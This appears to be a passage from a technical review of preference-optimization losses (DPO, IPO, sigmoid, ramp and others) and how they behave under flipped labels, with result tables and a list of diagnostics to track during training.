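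Im and Li then trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements about AI behavior, flipping up to half of the labels. Accuracy fell in much the same way under all three losses. The topic made more difference than the choice of loss. Accuracy tolerated more noise on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two clusters were far apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. IPO showed no sign of resisting noise better than the other two losses, but training made only two passes through the data, which may have been too few for memorization to matter.

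### Losses designed for noisy labels

Nishimori and colleagues propose losses that satisfy ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for some constant K. With a share ε of labels flipped, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

so its minimum does not move. The logistic, hinge and squared losses lack this symmetry. Two losses that have it are the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat sections.

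The first experiment trained image classifiers to pick the larger of two handwritten digits, with 100 passes through the data. The second trained Llama 3.2 3B on two preference datasets for one pass and used GPT-4o-mini to compare Llama's answers with reference answers. The table gives accuracy for the digit classifiers and win rates for the language model, with clean labels and with 40% of labels flipped.

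| Loss | Digits | UltraFeedback | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 89.8 → 58.3 | 60.3 → 55.5 | 84.5 → 79.6 |
| Hinge | 89.4 → 57.6 | | |
| Ramp | 92.2 → 70.8 | 61.2 → 59.5 | 85.5 → 79.7 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 → 68.8 | 63.3 → 60.7 | 85.8 → 82.1 |

DPO lost about 5 points on the language tasks, compared with 31 for the logistic loss on the digits. DPO's shorter training probably explains some of the difference, although the measures also differ.

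These tests did not include the squared loss. The most similar loss tested was the unhinged loss, 1 − z, because (z − 1)² equals −2z plus terms that do not depend on the label. The unhinged loss had the lowest accuracy on clean digits, 77.7%, but with 40% noise its accuracy was 61.6%, slightly higher than that of the logistic and hinge losses.

The sigmoid loss resists labeling errors by giving little weight to pairs that contradict the model. At β = 0.1 and a gap of −50, its update weight is 3% of its initial size, compared with about twice the initial size for DPO and 11 times for IPO with a target of 5. The sigmoid loss therefore also provides almost no correction when the model badly misorders a correctly labeled pair.

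### What to measure during training

A developer cannot tell from benchmark scores alone which failure has occurred, but can distinguish the main ones by recording the following measurements on fixed sets of training and held-out pairs.

| Measurement | Sign of trouble | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gap h of each pair | Far below the target, or falling after an earlier rise | Gap collapse or interference from other pairs |
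| Raw gap of each pair | Negative although h has reached the target | The reference model's wrong order remains |
| Share of pairs beyond the target | Large under IPO | The loss is pushing correct pairs back together |
| Log-probabilities of both responses | Both fall steeply | Probability is moving to responses outside the pair |
| Quality of generated text | Falls while the loss improves | Over-optimization or degenerate text |

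An average gap is not enough. If half the pairs have a gap of 15 and half have a gap of −5, the average is exactly 5, but no pair is at the target and half have moved in the wrong direction. For IPO, the loss reveals the spread:

average loss = (average gap − c)² + variance of the gaps

With a target of 5 and an average gap of 0.4, the squared-error loss is 21 if all pairs have the same gap and 121 if the gaps have a standard deviation of 10. The average gap also varies between runs. In four DPO runs by Xu and colleagues that differed only in random seed, it ranged from 152 to 2,219 after 1,000 steps.

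To find out why a pair's gap is too small, a developer can train a copy of the model on that pair alone. If the gap then reaches its target, other pairs were probably keeping it small. If it doesn't, the learning rate may be too low or the training too short. A developer who refreshes the reference model between rounds should also measure the gap against the original reference.

Text can stay good even when a high share of pairs is beyond the target. In the T5 experiment, the squared loss had a target of 2 at β = 0.5, but the average gap in the final batch was 4.7. If that figure comes from the β = 0.5 run, training overshot the target on many pairs and the summaries were still good. The chosen response's log-probability also fell in that run, so how far it falls matters more than whether it falls.

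Generated text should be tested separately because a model can rank pairs well and still write badly, as the ECHO experiments showed. A developer can sample answers to the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint, compare them with the starting model's answers and check for repetition and changes in length. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 3-point drop between two checkpoints may be due to chance.
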